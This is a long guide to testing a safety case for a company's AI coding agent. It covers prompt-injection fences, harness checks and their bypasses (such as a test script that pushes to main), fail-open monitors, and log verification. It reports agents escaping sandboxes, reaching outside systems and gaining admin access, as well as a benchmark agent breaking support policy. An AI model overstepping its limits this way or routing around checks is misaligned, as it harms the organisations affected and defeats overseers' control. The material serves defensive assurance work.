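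A script can check results by picking past tool calls at random and reading the same tickets directly from the tracker with a separate credential. It should compare each result with the ticket's state at the time of the call, because tickets change. If 5% of results were false, 60 random checks would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If 0.1% were false, the chance would be only about 6%. Before an action that is hard to undo, such as deleting a branch, the harness should therefore always check the result. The second source has to be independent of the first, because a dashboard that gets its data from the same MCP server would repeat the server's errors.

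## Enforcement and isolation: is every action checked and confined to its intended environment

A tool that works as described can still do damage if the model calls it for the wrong purpose, so the company relies on the harness to block such calls. The fifth assumption in its safety case is that the harness checks every action before it runs, and that every action stays inside its intended environment. The company needs confinement too, because the harness has little control over a command once it starts.

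### Complete mediation

Complete mediation requires every security-relevant access to pass through a tamper-resistant component that checks it. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the principle to computer security work of the 1970s. For an agent, the principle means that the model can reach tools and untrusted content only through a monitor, which allows or denies each request. In the coding agent, the harness is the monitor. It has to check reads as well as commands so that it can tighten the rules after the model reads untrusted content.

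Complete mediation is hard to achieve for an agent with a shell. Suppose the rules forbid pushes to the main branch, and the harness blocks any tool call that contains the push command. The agent could write a test file that pushes to main and then ask to run the tests. The harness would allow this because the request to run the tests doesn't contain the push command. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a check on a tool call can miss the effects of processes that the call starts. The harness would therefore have checked every tool call but not every action. The company has to limit the unchecked actions in some other way, for example by having the repository server reject pushes to main from the agent's account.

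Reviewing a tool before installation doesn't remove the need for a check when it runs. Li and colleagues give the example of an email skill whose code always sends whatever text the model supplies. Two versions of the skill share this code but have different instructions. The benign version has the model fill in a fixed template, and the malicious version has it copy a password into the message. They prove that if a review gives both versions the same verdict, nobody can safely use that verdict to exempt the skill from run-time checks. The result doesn't apply to a review that can tell the two versions apart.

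### Fences against prompt injection

Some defences against prompt injection are meant to make the model ignore planted instructions. Spotlighting, for instance, marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences, including spotlighting, by adapting to each one. Other defences limit what the model can do if it obeys the attacker.

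Dongol's paper aims to prove when such limits work. It compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor, but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker sends the same content but the user's secrets differ, and the attacker can see a difference between the runs. The deployed agent is relatively secure if the reference agent has all the same leaks.

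Suppose an assistant sends its user's calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. If a planted instruction tells it to "send your calendar", the assistant still counts as secure, because the instruction reveals only what a genuine request would have revealed. It counts as insecure if the instruction also makes it send a password reset code, which no meeting request could obtain.

The paper's main defence is a fence, meaning that when the agent first reads untrusted content, the monitor permanently removes every tool that an injection could call. Dongol proves that this makes every plan relatively secure, whatever the attacker writes, provided that each injection triggers at most one call, the moment at which the model obeys doesn't depend on the secrets or the monitor's answers, and the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. The fence also has to be in place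 by that first read. If it comes later, a planted instruction can run before then and send whatever the agent already has in memory.

Human approval also works better when it is specific. If the user approves the next use of the "send" tool, an injected call can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this. An attacker who can time messages might still learn whether the private data is identical to the approved message, but that is a much smaller leak.

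A monitor that denies every call satisfies the definition, so the agent's ability to do its work must be tested separately. An agent can also satisfy the definition when an injection reveals far more than the task would. Suppose the task lets the attacker guess a secret and learn whether the guess is right. For any two possible secrets, some guess distinguishes them, so an injection that reveals the whole secret adds no new leak under this definition. Avoiding this requires a stricter version, in which the reference agent's inputs can't depend on the secret.

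The coding agent's company can't cite the theorem, because Dongol excludes agents whose model chooses every call. Those agents have no fixed plan, and so no reference agent for comparison. The paper also covers only leaks, not an injection that deletes a branch without revealing anything. The company could still copy the fence by having the harness install the packages first, then cut off network access for the agent's commands, and only then let the model read the ticket. If the fix needed another package, a developer would have to start a new session.

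### Seven assumptions behind the proofs

Dongol's theorems hold only if the deployed software meets seven assumptions. The table lists each assumption in plain words, with an ordinary deployment that would violate it.

| Assumption | What it requires | A deployment that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution | Trusted software runs the plan, so the model can't skip or change steps | The plan is a to-do list in the prompt, and the model decides when to follow it |
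| Complete mediation | All use of tools and untrusted sources goes through the monitor, which handles requests one by one | The agent has a browser that the monitor doesn't control |
| Mediated reads | Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read | The harness automatically adds new customer emails to the prompt |
| Silent denials | A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see | The agent replies in a public ticket that it wasn't allowed to open a link |
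| Limited observation | The attacker can't see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps | The chat window loads an image from an address in the agent's reply, so the image's owner sees the request |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model kept from untrusted content | A memory feature brings notes from yesterday's web pages into today's task |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to the sources that the agent treats as trusted | The agent trusts a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers |

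Several of these failures come from convenient features. A coding agent may save notes in the repository and load them the next day. If a malicious ticket influenced those notes, the next session begins with the attacker's text in the prompt, even though the developer opened a new window. Similarly, an issue tracker can no longer be trusted as a channel once customers can file tickets in it.

Dongol considers complete mediation and mediated reads established if the harness itself checks and then executes every call and fetch. This is much easier with a fixed set of simple tools than with a shell, which can start any program on the machine.

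### What three systems trust

Designers of security software often state their assumptions as a trusted computing base, the set of components that must work correctly for a security claim to hold. Three recent systems for controlling agents differ in how their designers set out what they trust.

AGATE checks whether the operator or a genuine approval permits an action, and whether the action would move data from a registered source to somewhere it shouldn't go. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that applies a permission policy to each call the model proposes. PACE checks each call just before it runs by tracing where its arguments came from and comparing its effects with what the user's authenticated request allows. Li and colleagues state PACE's assumptions mainly as premises of their proofs.

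| System | What has to work correctly | What it doesn't trust | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGATE | Its decision code, adapters, policy, stored state and evidence; the host's interception of calls, delivery of approvals and access controls | Tool descriptions and results, skills, messages from other agents, the model's claims | Leaks of data that the agent has rewritten or translated |
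| Agentao | The host application and enforcement code; the operating system, file permissions and process isolation | Tool outputs, outside content, plugin and server descriptions, the model's plans | Harm from a compromised host, or from an outside service after an authorised request |
| PACE | Complete mediation, correct labels and tool schemas, blocking that takes effect in time, decisions still current when the call runs | Skills, tool descriptions, retrieved pages and other text from outside | Leaks through undeclared reads, calls hidden inside a tool, or paraphrased secrets |

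AGATE's trusted computing base includes only some parts of the harness, but Zhang and colleagues remark that AGATE still depends on the parts left out. If the harness never passes one kind of tool call to AGATE, those calls run unchecked, even if AGATE's own code has no errors. If the harness reports an approval that nobody gave, AGATE treats it as real permission. A short list of trusted components may therefore mean that the system is simple to check, or only that its designers left out components it depends on.

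Agentao's list is short because it includes the entire host application as a single item, so it does little to help a reviewer decide where to look for faults. PACE's premises are more precise but harder to test. For example, someone has to establish that each tool's schema declares all of its relevant effects. Li and colleagues concede that the component that verifies a decision shares code and labels with the one that prepared it, so neither would detect an omission common to both.

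The proofs and experiments also concern different configurations of PACE. The certified configuration blocks a call if the trace of its arguments requires it. The tested configuration can restore such a call when the user's request authorises its effects, and can repair a call without rechecking the result. The company therefore couldn't combine the proofs and test results in a safety case as if they described one system.

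The test results are nevertheless strong. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, the most successful group of attacks worked 100% of the time against an undefended agent based on GPT-5.6 Luna and about 8% of the time with PACE. The agent's score on its ordinary tasks fell from about 74% to 72%. PACE did less well on part of another benchmark, where it reduced the attack success rate from about 51% to 31%. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for attacks whose goals lay outside the user's authority. The search succeeded on 21 of 30 targets against the undefended agent and on none against PACE, which puts the upper confidence limit for the success rate against PACE at 11.4%.

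A strict gate can block legitimate work. In AGATE's tests, six of eleven harmless file-processing tasks triggered at least one refusal, mostly because they involved copying text from one file to another. In a simulated attack on a mailbox, AGATE refused a request, the agent changed the request's parameters, and a later call to the deletion tool went through. The company should therefore have an engineer review repeated attempts after a refusal, even if each later call seems acceptable.

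### When the check breaks or cannot block

A check fails closed if actions can't run while it is broken, and fails open if they run anyway. Failing open lets developers keep working during a fault, but the safety case then depends on how often the check is available. If the check is down 0.1% of the time and the agents run 1,000 commands a day, about one command a day runs unchecked. The number could be much higher if an attacker can cause the fault, for instance with an input so long that the check times out.

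Some installations of a security product can't block actions even when they work correctly. AGATE can refuse calls on DeepSeek Harness, but the version Zhang and colleagues tested on OpenCode only recorded its findings. On OpenClaw, they tested it in a set-up that recorded findings and failed open, meaning that calls went ahead if the check itself failed. A safety case that stated only that AGATE is installed would not show whether it can stop an action.

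The study's comparison of two platforms doesn't measure how much blocking helps. The call the researchers were looking for appeared in all twelve business scenarios on OpenCode, but in only two on DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls. In one of those two, the call was a legitimate message. But in these rounds, only the agents on OpenCode received the instruction containing the scenario's content, so the agents on DeepSeek Harness may have had less reason to make the call.

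Jin and colleagues say that Agentao fails closed for malformed calls, unknown tools and cases where the agent's authority is unclear. But their published decision procedure ends by allowing any call that no rule matches, unless the tool is marked as needing confirmation. If whoever adds a tool forgets the mark, the tool can run without anyone being asked. The read-only mode similarly depends on each tool's read-only label, which can be misleading. The company should set the final default to "ask" for attended sessions and "deny" for unattended ones.

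### Three evaluations in which isolation failed

Isolation is meant to limit the damage when a check misses something. In 2026, agents in evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI acted outside the intended environment or beyond its intended targets. These cases show that experienced evaluators can be wrong about the boundaries of their own systems. They happened in tests, not ordinary deployments, so they don't measure how often a customer's agent would do the same.

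OpenAI believed it was running its cybersecurity evaluations in "a secure environment", according to a heading in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident. METR (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI wrongly assumed that separate sandboxes kept the agents apart and away from outside systems, even though the agents could all reach a shared internal service. Agents had already used this service to communicate in May, according to OpenAI's report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of May.

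The models were also running with reduced safeguards. *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (Underhill, 2026) adds that an internal research model was responsible for most of the activity. A released model with its normal safeguards might have behaved differently, but the sandboxes would have been no better isolated.

At Anthropic, the false assumption was about configuration. Claude models got into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The people running the tests presumably believed that the environment matched its design and that the models could reach only test targets. Reviewers can't find this kind of error in a design document, because the running system may differ from a sound design.

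Some agents in AISI's simulated network directed their actions at real people and organisations, although evaluators who build such a network expect agents to deal only with simulated targets. A fictional setting doesn't confine an agent unless the environment also prevents contact with the real world.

The coding agent's company could make any of these mistakes. Its developers' agents may share a package cache, a build server and an issue tracker, and an agent that can write to one of these can leave text or files for another agent to read. An update may have undone one of the sandbox's originally correct settings. A test copy of the tracker may still send email to real customers.

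OpenAI concluded that safeguards need to work as fast as the agents do, which favours controls that block actions automatically over alarms that wait for a person to respond. In October 2026, OpenAI also ran containment tests, in which models tried to escape their environments. Few customers could repeat such tests at that scale, but a company can learn most of what it needs to know about its own deployment from ordinary network and access tests.

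### Testing enforcement and isolation

An engineer should first try to make outbound connections from the place where the agent's commands run, using the agent's account. The targets should include a server the company owns outside its network, internal servers the agent doesn't need, the developer's machine and another agent's sandbox. The engineer should test name lookups separately, because they can carry data out even when ordinary web traffic is blocked. The engineer should also check the outside server's log, because data may have left even if the sandbox shows an error. The test should include a connection to a permitted address, because if that fails too, the network may simply have been down.

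The engineer should run these tests on the actual deployment. Zhang and colleagues tested whether an agent could reach AGATE's own files, but their probe checked the default location and the deployment kept the files elsewhere. The test therefore did not show whether an agent could have reached the real files.

The engineer should next list everything the sandboxes share, including package caches, build servers, log stores, trackers and storage folders, and note who can read and write to each item. The engineer can then have one agent leave a harmless marker in each place and a second agent look for it. If the second agent finds a marker, the two agents are not isolated from each other, and the engineer should record this in the safety case.

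The list should also cover every credential the agent's account can read, including those in environment variables, configuration files and saved logins, and keys that a cloud server supplies automatically. The engineer should record what each credential permits, not what the company intends the agent to do with it. If a key meant for reading tickets can also delete projects, the safety case has to assume the agent can delete projects until somebody replaces the key.

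To find out whether the permission check fails closed, the engineer picks a harmless action that the rules normally allow, such as creating a marker file, and confirms that it works. The engineer then causes one fault at a time and requests the action again:

- Stop the process that evaluates the rules.
- Delay its answer beyond the time limit.
- Make it return an answer that the harness can't read.
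- Remove or damage the file that contains the rules.

The marker file should not appear in any of these cases. A forbidden action would make a poor test because the sandbox might block it and hide the harness's failure to do so. The engineer should also request a tool that no rule mentions, to test the default, and repeat all the tests after each harness update.

Approvals need their own test. After approving a command, the engineer changes an argument and has the agent request it again. The harness should require a new approval, both in this case and when the original approval has expired. AGATE ties each approval to the exact arguments and, by default, limits it to 30 minutes and three uses. Three uses may be convenient for a test run but too many for a command that deletes data.

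Finally, the engineer can look for actions that bypass the harness. A script the agent is allowed to run can start a second program, which writes a file and contacts the company's outside server. If the harness records the script but not what the second program did, it doesn't completely mediate the agent's actions. The sandbox then has to contain those effects, and the safety case should cite the sandbox tests as evidence. The harness's log can't reveal such gaps by itself. Zhang and colleagues warn that an action that bypasses the monitor may leave no record and no sign that one is missing.

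## Records: are tool inputs and outputs logged completely and truthfully

The sixth assumption in the company's safety case is that the logs record tool inputs and outputs completely and truthfully. A log is complete if every action has an entry, and truthful if each entry matches what happened. To test either property, the company must first decide which event an entry describes, because a single tool call involves several.

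### Five records of one action

Suppose a developer asks the agent to delete an old branch called login-old. The model writes a call to delete login-old. A malicious router changes the branch name to login, and the harness receives and approves the altered call. The tool runs it, and the repository server deletes the branch login. An automatic job then removes the test site built from that branch. The tool returns "branch deleted", and the model tells the developer that login-old is gone.

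| Record | Who writes it | In the example | Conclusions that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The call the model produced | The provider | Delete login-old | Whether the model chose this action |
| The call the harness received | The harness | Delete login | Whether the permission rules allowed the call and, compared with the provider's record, whether anyone altered it |
| The call the tool executed | The tool's operator, or the operating system for a local command | Delete login | Whether the approved call ran unchanged |
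| The real effect | The systems that changed | The branch login and its test site are gone | Whether the action did harm or left its intended environment |
| The result shown to the model | The harness, or the provider if the router could have altered it again | "Branch deleted" | Whether the model had the facts it needed, and whether its report was honest |

If a company kept only the harness's log, it would blame the model for picking the wrong branch, even though every entry in that log was true.

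The test system in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies part of this distinction. Every tool call passes through a gateway that records the call, the tool's true result and the result the agent saw. The two results differ when the testers simulate an attacker who adds text to a tool's output or replaces it. A script then judges the run from the recorded calls, the agent's replies and the final state of the environment, without assuming that the agent's account of what happened is true. If the gateway kept only the true result, an agent that acted on false information would appear to have ignored correct information.

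### Tools and reasoning the customer cannot see

Some providers run tools, such as web search or code execution, on their own servers and add the results to the conversation. The call becomes visible to the harness only when the reply arrives, so the harness can save whatever the reply contains but can't check the call before it runs. The company's firewall has no record of the call because the traffic never crosses the company's network. A safety case that covers such a tool therefore depends on the provider's account of what the tool did. If that isn't good enough, the company can turn the tool off and run an equivalent on its own machines.

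Customers often can't see the model's reasoning either. Feng and colleagues note that most agent programs in use expose tool calls and replies but not the internal reasoning. They leave reasoning out of their tests because, in their view, actions and their effects determine whether a safety violation occurred. That is reasonable for a claim about lost code, but a claim about the model's aims is harder to support this way. If the agent removes a security check from the login code, the company can record the change and look for a planted instruction in the results shown to the model. If it finds none, it can't tell from the records whether the agent removed the check by mistake or on purpose. If a provider supplies a summary of the reasoning, the log should label it as a summary.

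### Correct outputs that hide forbidden effects

Many companies judge an agent by its output, such as whether the login test passes. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can miss. They started from a real case. OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal information, and somebody published a copy on Hugging Face that also loaded information-stealing malware.

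Xu and colleagues gave agents ordinary jobs, such as redacting a document, transcribing speech or converting a table, and a choice of three similarly named programs for each. All three returned the same correct output on the test inputs, and only one was harmful. This program, which they call a functional counterfeit, also did one forbidden thing, such as sending out data, writing outside the target folder or reading an unrelated file. The agent could read all the code before choosing. Everything ran in a sandbox without network access, so the counterfeit only simulated sending data out. One check compared the output with the expected output, and another recorded which program had run and what it had done.

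In the main experiment, four models each worked on 15 versions of the tasks, with the counterfeit in each of the three positions on the list, for a total of 180 runs. All 180 outputs were correct, including those from the 27 runs (15%) in which the agent ran the counterfeit. Those 27 were all among the 60 runs in which the counterfeit came first on the list. In a wider test of 20 models, agents ran the counterfeit in 167 of 1,500 runs, and all 167 outputs were correct.

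Xu and colleagues also prove that checking the output alone can't solve the problem. A safe run and a compromised run can have the same request, input and output, and an evaluator who sees only those three things can't tell the runs apart. If the two runs are equally likely, the evaluator can't be right more than half the time. A more capable evaluator would do no better without a record of what the program did.

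Telling the agent to compare all three programs reduced failures from 27 in 60 runs to none when the harmful line was in the main file. In another experiment, which also hid the harmful code in files that the program imports, comparison reduced failures from 34 to 9 in 216 runs. But the agents needed a harmless alternative. Seven models never ran the counterfeit when they could choose among three programs, but ran it in 55 of 175 runs when it was the only one available. A coding agent that needs a particular package may well have no alternative.

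One in three programs was malicious by design, so these rates don't estimate how often an agent encounters a malicious program in ordinary work, but they do show which records the company needs. In the 60-run comparison, the agent had read the harmful code before every failure, so the record of results shown to the model would contain the code, and a patient reviewer could find it. If the code is in an imported file that the agent never opened, the evidence will be in the operating system's record of connections and file access.

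### What an unflagged run shows

Even with good records, somebody has to decide what to look for. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) applied several checks in turn to the same records. These were 456 published runs of a telephone support agent on the τ²-bench benchmark, with four attempts at each of 114 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the agent, and another model acted as the customer.

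| Check added | What it looks for | Total runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | A wrong final outcome | 231 |
| Rule checker | Violations of 19 rules taken from the support policy | 391 |
| Support check | Claims and data top-ups that the agent's own readings don't support | 401 |
| Early-warning monitor | Patterns in a run that tend to precede failure | 407 |

In one run, the agent read that a customer's contract had ended, restored the phone line anyway, and transferred the customer to a human. The policy forbids restoring the line in that case, but the benchmark required only the transfer and gave the run full marks. The agent broke this rule in 30 of the 32 runs where it applied, and the benchmark passed 22 of those 30. In another run, the agent read twice that a customer had used 8.7 of 15 gigabytes, told the customer there was plenty left, and then sold a top-up for $2. No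 rule forbade this unjustified sale, so only the support check caught it.

None of the checks flagged the remaining 49 runs. Huang warns that these runs are "not evidence of compliance", because the checks would miss any failure outside their targets. Huang's count also excludes a twentieth rule, about message format, which the agent broke in 452 runs. Including that rule would leave at most four runs unflagged.

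These checks cannot verify every requirement. The records show whether a tool returned "contract ended", but not whether the contract had ended. An evaluator can therefore use them to check the rule "never restore a line after a record shows that its contract has ended". Checking the rule "never restore a line whose contract has ended" requires another source that shows the contract's true state.

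Huang records all of this in a ledger that lists each requirement as established, addressed but not established, or unaddressed. Each entry applies to one deployment. For example, a gate that checks calls before they run would have blocked all 30 forbidden restorations. Huang counts this result for a deployment that has the gate, provided every relevant call passes through it, but still lists the original deployment as having broken the rule.

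The ledger also prevents an evaluator from counting one piece of evidence twice. The early-warning monitor and the benchmark had 161 flagged runs in common, compared with about 93 expected if the two checks were independent. Huang had trained the monitor on the benchmark's verdicts, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The monitor also missed all 30 forbidden restorations.

The checks were simplified versions of published methods, and Huang doesn't claim that the rules are a complete account of the policy. The counts are therefore weak evidence of how well the methods work in general. The layout is still worth copying. In its weekly review, the company should replace "no problems found" with a list of what the engineer checked, for which dates and tools, and what nobody checked.

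### How much the laboratories reviewed

A review finds a harmful action only if the logs record it, somebody reviews the record, and the reviewer recognises the action as harmful. If the logs record 99% of harmful actions, somebody reviews 10% of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of the ones they review, the review finds about 8% of harmful actions. Laboratories mostly publish only the share of recorded actions that somebody reviews, and only for some kinds of work.

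OpenAI had a model review about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, with a delay of roughly 30 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code*. Anthropic's monitoring also ran after a session had ended, and its staff reviewed about thirty summaries a week. A warning could therefore arrive after someone had merged the code. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which models a laboratory's internal use of a coding agent, finds that reviewers get no real-time input from monitoring when they decide whether to merge code. They rely mainly on the developer's endorsement, the agent's code and explanation, and fixed policies.

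The 99.9% figure applied to coding traffic, so citing it as coverage of all OpenAI's agents would have been wrong. The most serious incident began in a cybersecurity evaluation, from which OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face in July. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on that evaluation. OpenAI has said that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training and inference that used tools.

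In August, OpenAI extended the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After 7 August it added all use of Astra with tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For likely violations of critical boundaries, the responsible teams then had 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they could not, they were expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

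The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by late October the monitoring covered all internal traffic from Codex and some external deployments. A customer shouldn't assume that its own traffic is covered. For many workloads, inexpensive detectors first inspect the model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to a reviewing model. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the detectors clear, so a harmful event they miss has a 5% chance of being sampled. If events are sampled independently, the detectors would have to miss about 59 for the reviewer to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

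Internal Codex traffic skips the detectors and goes straight to the reviewing model. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the review happens at the end of each turn and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to make room. OpenAI is moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes. Until then, an agent on a long turn can do a lot before its first review.

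### Gaps at Anthropic

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap in safeguards that Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and converse with Claude. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting intended for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged traffic.

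The shared switch matters most for a safety case. If a filter fails while its log still works, somebody can notice the harmful requests in the log. Here the same setting disabled both, so an empty list of flagged requests looked like good behaviour. Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a source of risk in its first risk report, published in February while the gap was still open. It has since raised its rating of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low.

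The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could review them afterwards. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to read every message people sent in the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 of the tests, chosen at random. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses. The review is reassuring but incomplete, because staff had no reason to open transcripts that Sonnet 5 missed. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist.

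Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms from an outside tip. A few contractors had obtained an access key and used models outside their assigned work, including Claude Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

Among the incidents thezvi lists from the August report is one in which unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources also ran without monitoring. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identifies evaluations, especially those run by third parties, as the part its monitoring had missed. Anthropic had watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can easily miss rare events. If 10% of transcripts were sampled, an evaluation with three harmful runs would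 have a 27% chance of having any of them reviewed. Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents and added a classifier to its internal cyber evaluations that can block an escape attempt before the tool call runs.

### OpenAI's replay of the July incident

OpenAI tested its newer monitoring on the recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes its staff would have had time to stop them.

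The result shows that the new system can recognise this incident from its records, but it is weaker evidence that the system would recognise the next one. OpenAI built the system after studying the incident, ran the replay itself and, according to Diario TI, has published no independent validation. Live agents might also behave differently under monitoring, which a replay of recorded activity can't test. An alert stops nothing unless somebody acts on it, and OpenAI conceded in its incident report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

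The September escape through DNS is better evidence because it was a live event and new to the system. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But it is only one case, and nobody can count any escapes that the monitors missed.

### Write-once storage

An agent or attacker who controls a machine can edit the logs on it. This is a practical concern because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI's September guidelines recommend write-once storage for agents' transcripts. Such storage accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions until a set date. With suitable settings, even an administrator can't override the block. It also prevents accidental deletion, such as by a clean-up script that would remove records an investigator needs.

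Write-once storage preserves whatever arrives, so it can't repair a record that was wrong or missing from the start:

- An event that nobody logged stays unlogged. Write-once storage would not have recovered the flagged requests that Anthropic's setting kept out of the log.
- A false entry stays false. If the router alters a call before the harness writes it down, the storage protects the altered version.
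- Entries that wait on the agent's machine before upload are still open to editing.
- A password that reaches the log by mistake stays there until the retention period ends.

Sequence numbers help reviewers detect missing entries. If entry 4,012 follows entry 4,010, someone should look for 4,011. A component that the agent can't control has to assign the numbers, and reviewers can't use them to detect actions that never received one. Entries lost from the end of a log leave no gap in the numbering, so the harness should send a regular signal, even when the agent is idle, so that reviewers can notice when it stops.

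### Testing the records

An engineer can measure completeness by causing events on purpose and counting how many reach the log. These events should include difficult cases: a refused call, a call that times out, an output long enough for the log to truncate, a file written by a program that a script started, and a call made just before the agent crashes. Suppose the engineer plants 60 events and finds 57 in the log, or 95%. The three missing events matter more than the percentage, because if all three were time-outs, the company has found a specific fault that it can fix. If all 60 appear, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 5% on the share of events that the log misses, provided that the planted events resemble real ones.

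Next, the engineer compares the log with records that the agent and harness can't write to. For the coding agent, these are the repository server's audit log, the tracker's change history, the firewall's list of connections and the audit records of any cloud service it uses. For sensitive workloads, OpenAI's system similarly compares transcripts with network logs before deciding whether to alert a person. The agent needs its own account on each service, or the engineer can't tell its actions from a developer's. Some cloud services record changes by default but record reads only if the customer turns on read logging.

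The comparison gives two shares:

Completeness = matched events / all agent events in the independent record

Confirmation = matched events / all logged events that should appear in the independent record

Suppose the repository server recorded 1,000 changes from the agent's account last week, the agent's log contains 995, and 985 appear in both. Completeness is 98.5% (985 of 1,000) and confirmation is 99.0% (985 of 995). The 15 unlogged changes could come from a script that started another program, or from someone else using the agent's key. The 10 logged changes missing from the server's record could be requests that the server rejected, or false entries. The engineer should explain all 25, because even one unlogged change could have put malicious code in a release.

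The shares depend on how the engineer matches entries between the two records. Request numbers are best where both records have them. Otherwise, the engineer can match on account, target and time, using each entry only once. A wide time window inflates the shares, because an unlogged change can match the entry for a different change. Firewall records are harder to match because one command can open many connections, so the engineer should list the destinations that no logged command explains. Neither share counts events missing from both records, but planted events can reveal such gaps.

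The engineer tests the log storage separately by writing a harmless entry and trying to change and delete it, first with the agent's account and then with an administrator's. Then the engineer stops the logging service and requests a harmless action. If the action runs, the agent can work without a record, and the safety case has to state how soon somebody would notice that logging had stopped.

The engineer's manager can test the weekly log review by planting ten events it should catch, such as a connection to an unlisted address, without telling the engineer which week. If the engineer finds only four, the company can still use the logs to investigate an incident it already knows about, but the safety case shouldn't rely on the weekly review to discover one.

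## Testing one deployment from start to finish

The company now has at least a partial check for each of its six assumptions, and a manager has to decide whether to approve the coding agent. Engineers should test the records first, because they read most of the other results from the logs. If the log drops calls that time out, a scope test will miss any forbidden action that timed out. The company's results below are invented for illustration.

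### The assumption register

An assumption register has one row for each assumption. The first table gives the exact statements and what the company found out about them.

| Row | Exact statement | Who controls it | Evidence obtainable | Test | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | On the company's tickets, the model uses only the access that the ticket needs | The provider | The company's trial, the provider's published tests | Obstructed tickets | Passed: no violation in 60 |
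| Identity | The provider serves the model that its safety testers assessed | The provider | Model name in replies, weekly prompts, contract | None that settles it | Unknown: no change seen in 12 weeks |
| Path | The router passes traffic on unaltered, and only to the provider | The company, the router's developers | Pinned version, firewall log | Stored replies, decoy keys | Passed: 2,000 tool calls unaltered, no decoy used |
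| Tools | Tools have only their declared effects and return true results | The company, the tracker server's operator | Sandbox traces, the tracker's change history | Declared against observed effects, random result checks | Passed, but nobody can test whether the tracker server keeps copies |
| Enforcement | The harness checks every command before it runs, and the sandbox confines it | The company, the harness's developers | Settings, network tests | Deliberate faults, outbound connections | Failed: commands ran when the check was slow |
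| Records | The log holds every tool call with its true input and output | The company | The log, the repository server's own records | Planted events, comparison of records | Passed after one fix: all 60 events found |

The second table continues the same rows.

| Row | Consequence if false | Owner | Change that reopens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The agent may misuse any access it has | Head of developer tools | New model, new tool, longer time limit |
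| Identity | The provider's tests describe another model | Procurement manager | New model ID, host or fallback, alarm from the weekly prompts |
| Path | The agent runs commands the model didn't write, or keys leak | Platform engineer | Router update, new hop |
| Tools | The agent leaks tickets or acts on false ones | Tracker administrator | Changed tool definition, new tool |
| Enforcement | Forbidden commands run | Security engineer | Harness or sandbox update, new model, new exception to the rules |
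| Records | The weekly review and most results above lose their support | Log administrator | Harness update, new log format, new model |

Each statement has to be specific enough to refute. An engineer can't refute "the harness is secure", but can refute "the harness checks every command before it runs" by finding one command that ran unchecked.

The owner is the person who must act when a row reopens, even if somebody else controls the component. A real register would name a person and a deputy. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) explains why an agent can't fill this role. An organisation can question or discipline a colleague who signs off on a change, but an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility.

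### A pass: the agent stays in scope

Before the trial, the manager set the pass mark at no violations in 60 obstructed tickets, and the agent met it. By the 3/n rule, up to about 5% of such tickets could still end in a violation. If 400 of the company's 10,000 tickets a year are obstructed, that could mean up to 20 violations a year, or 40 if the model recognised half of the test tickets as tests. The trial therefore suggests that the model doesn't often leave its scope, but it can't show that it never does.

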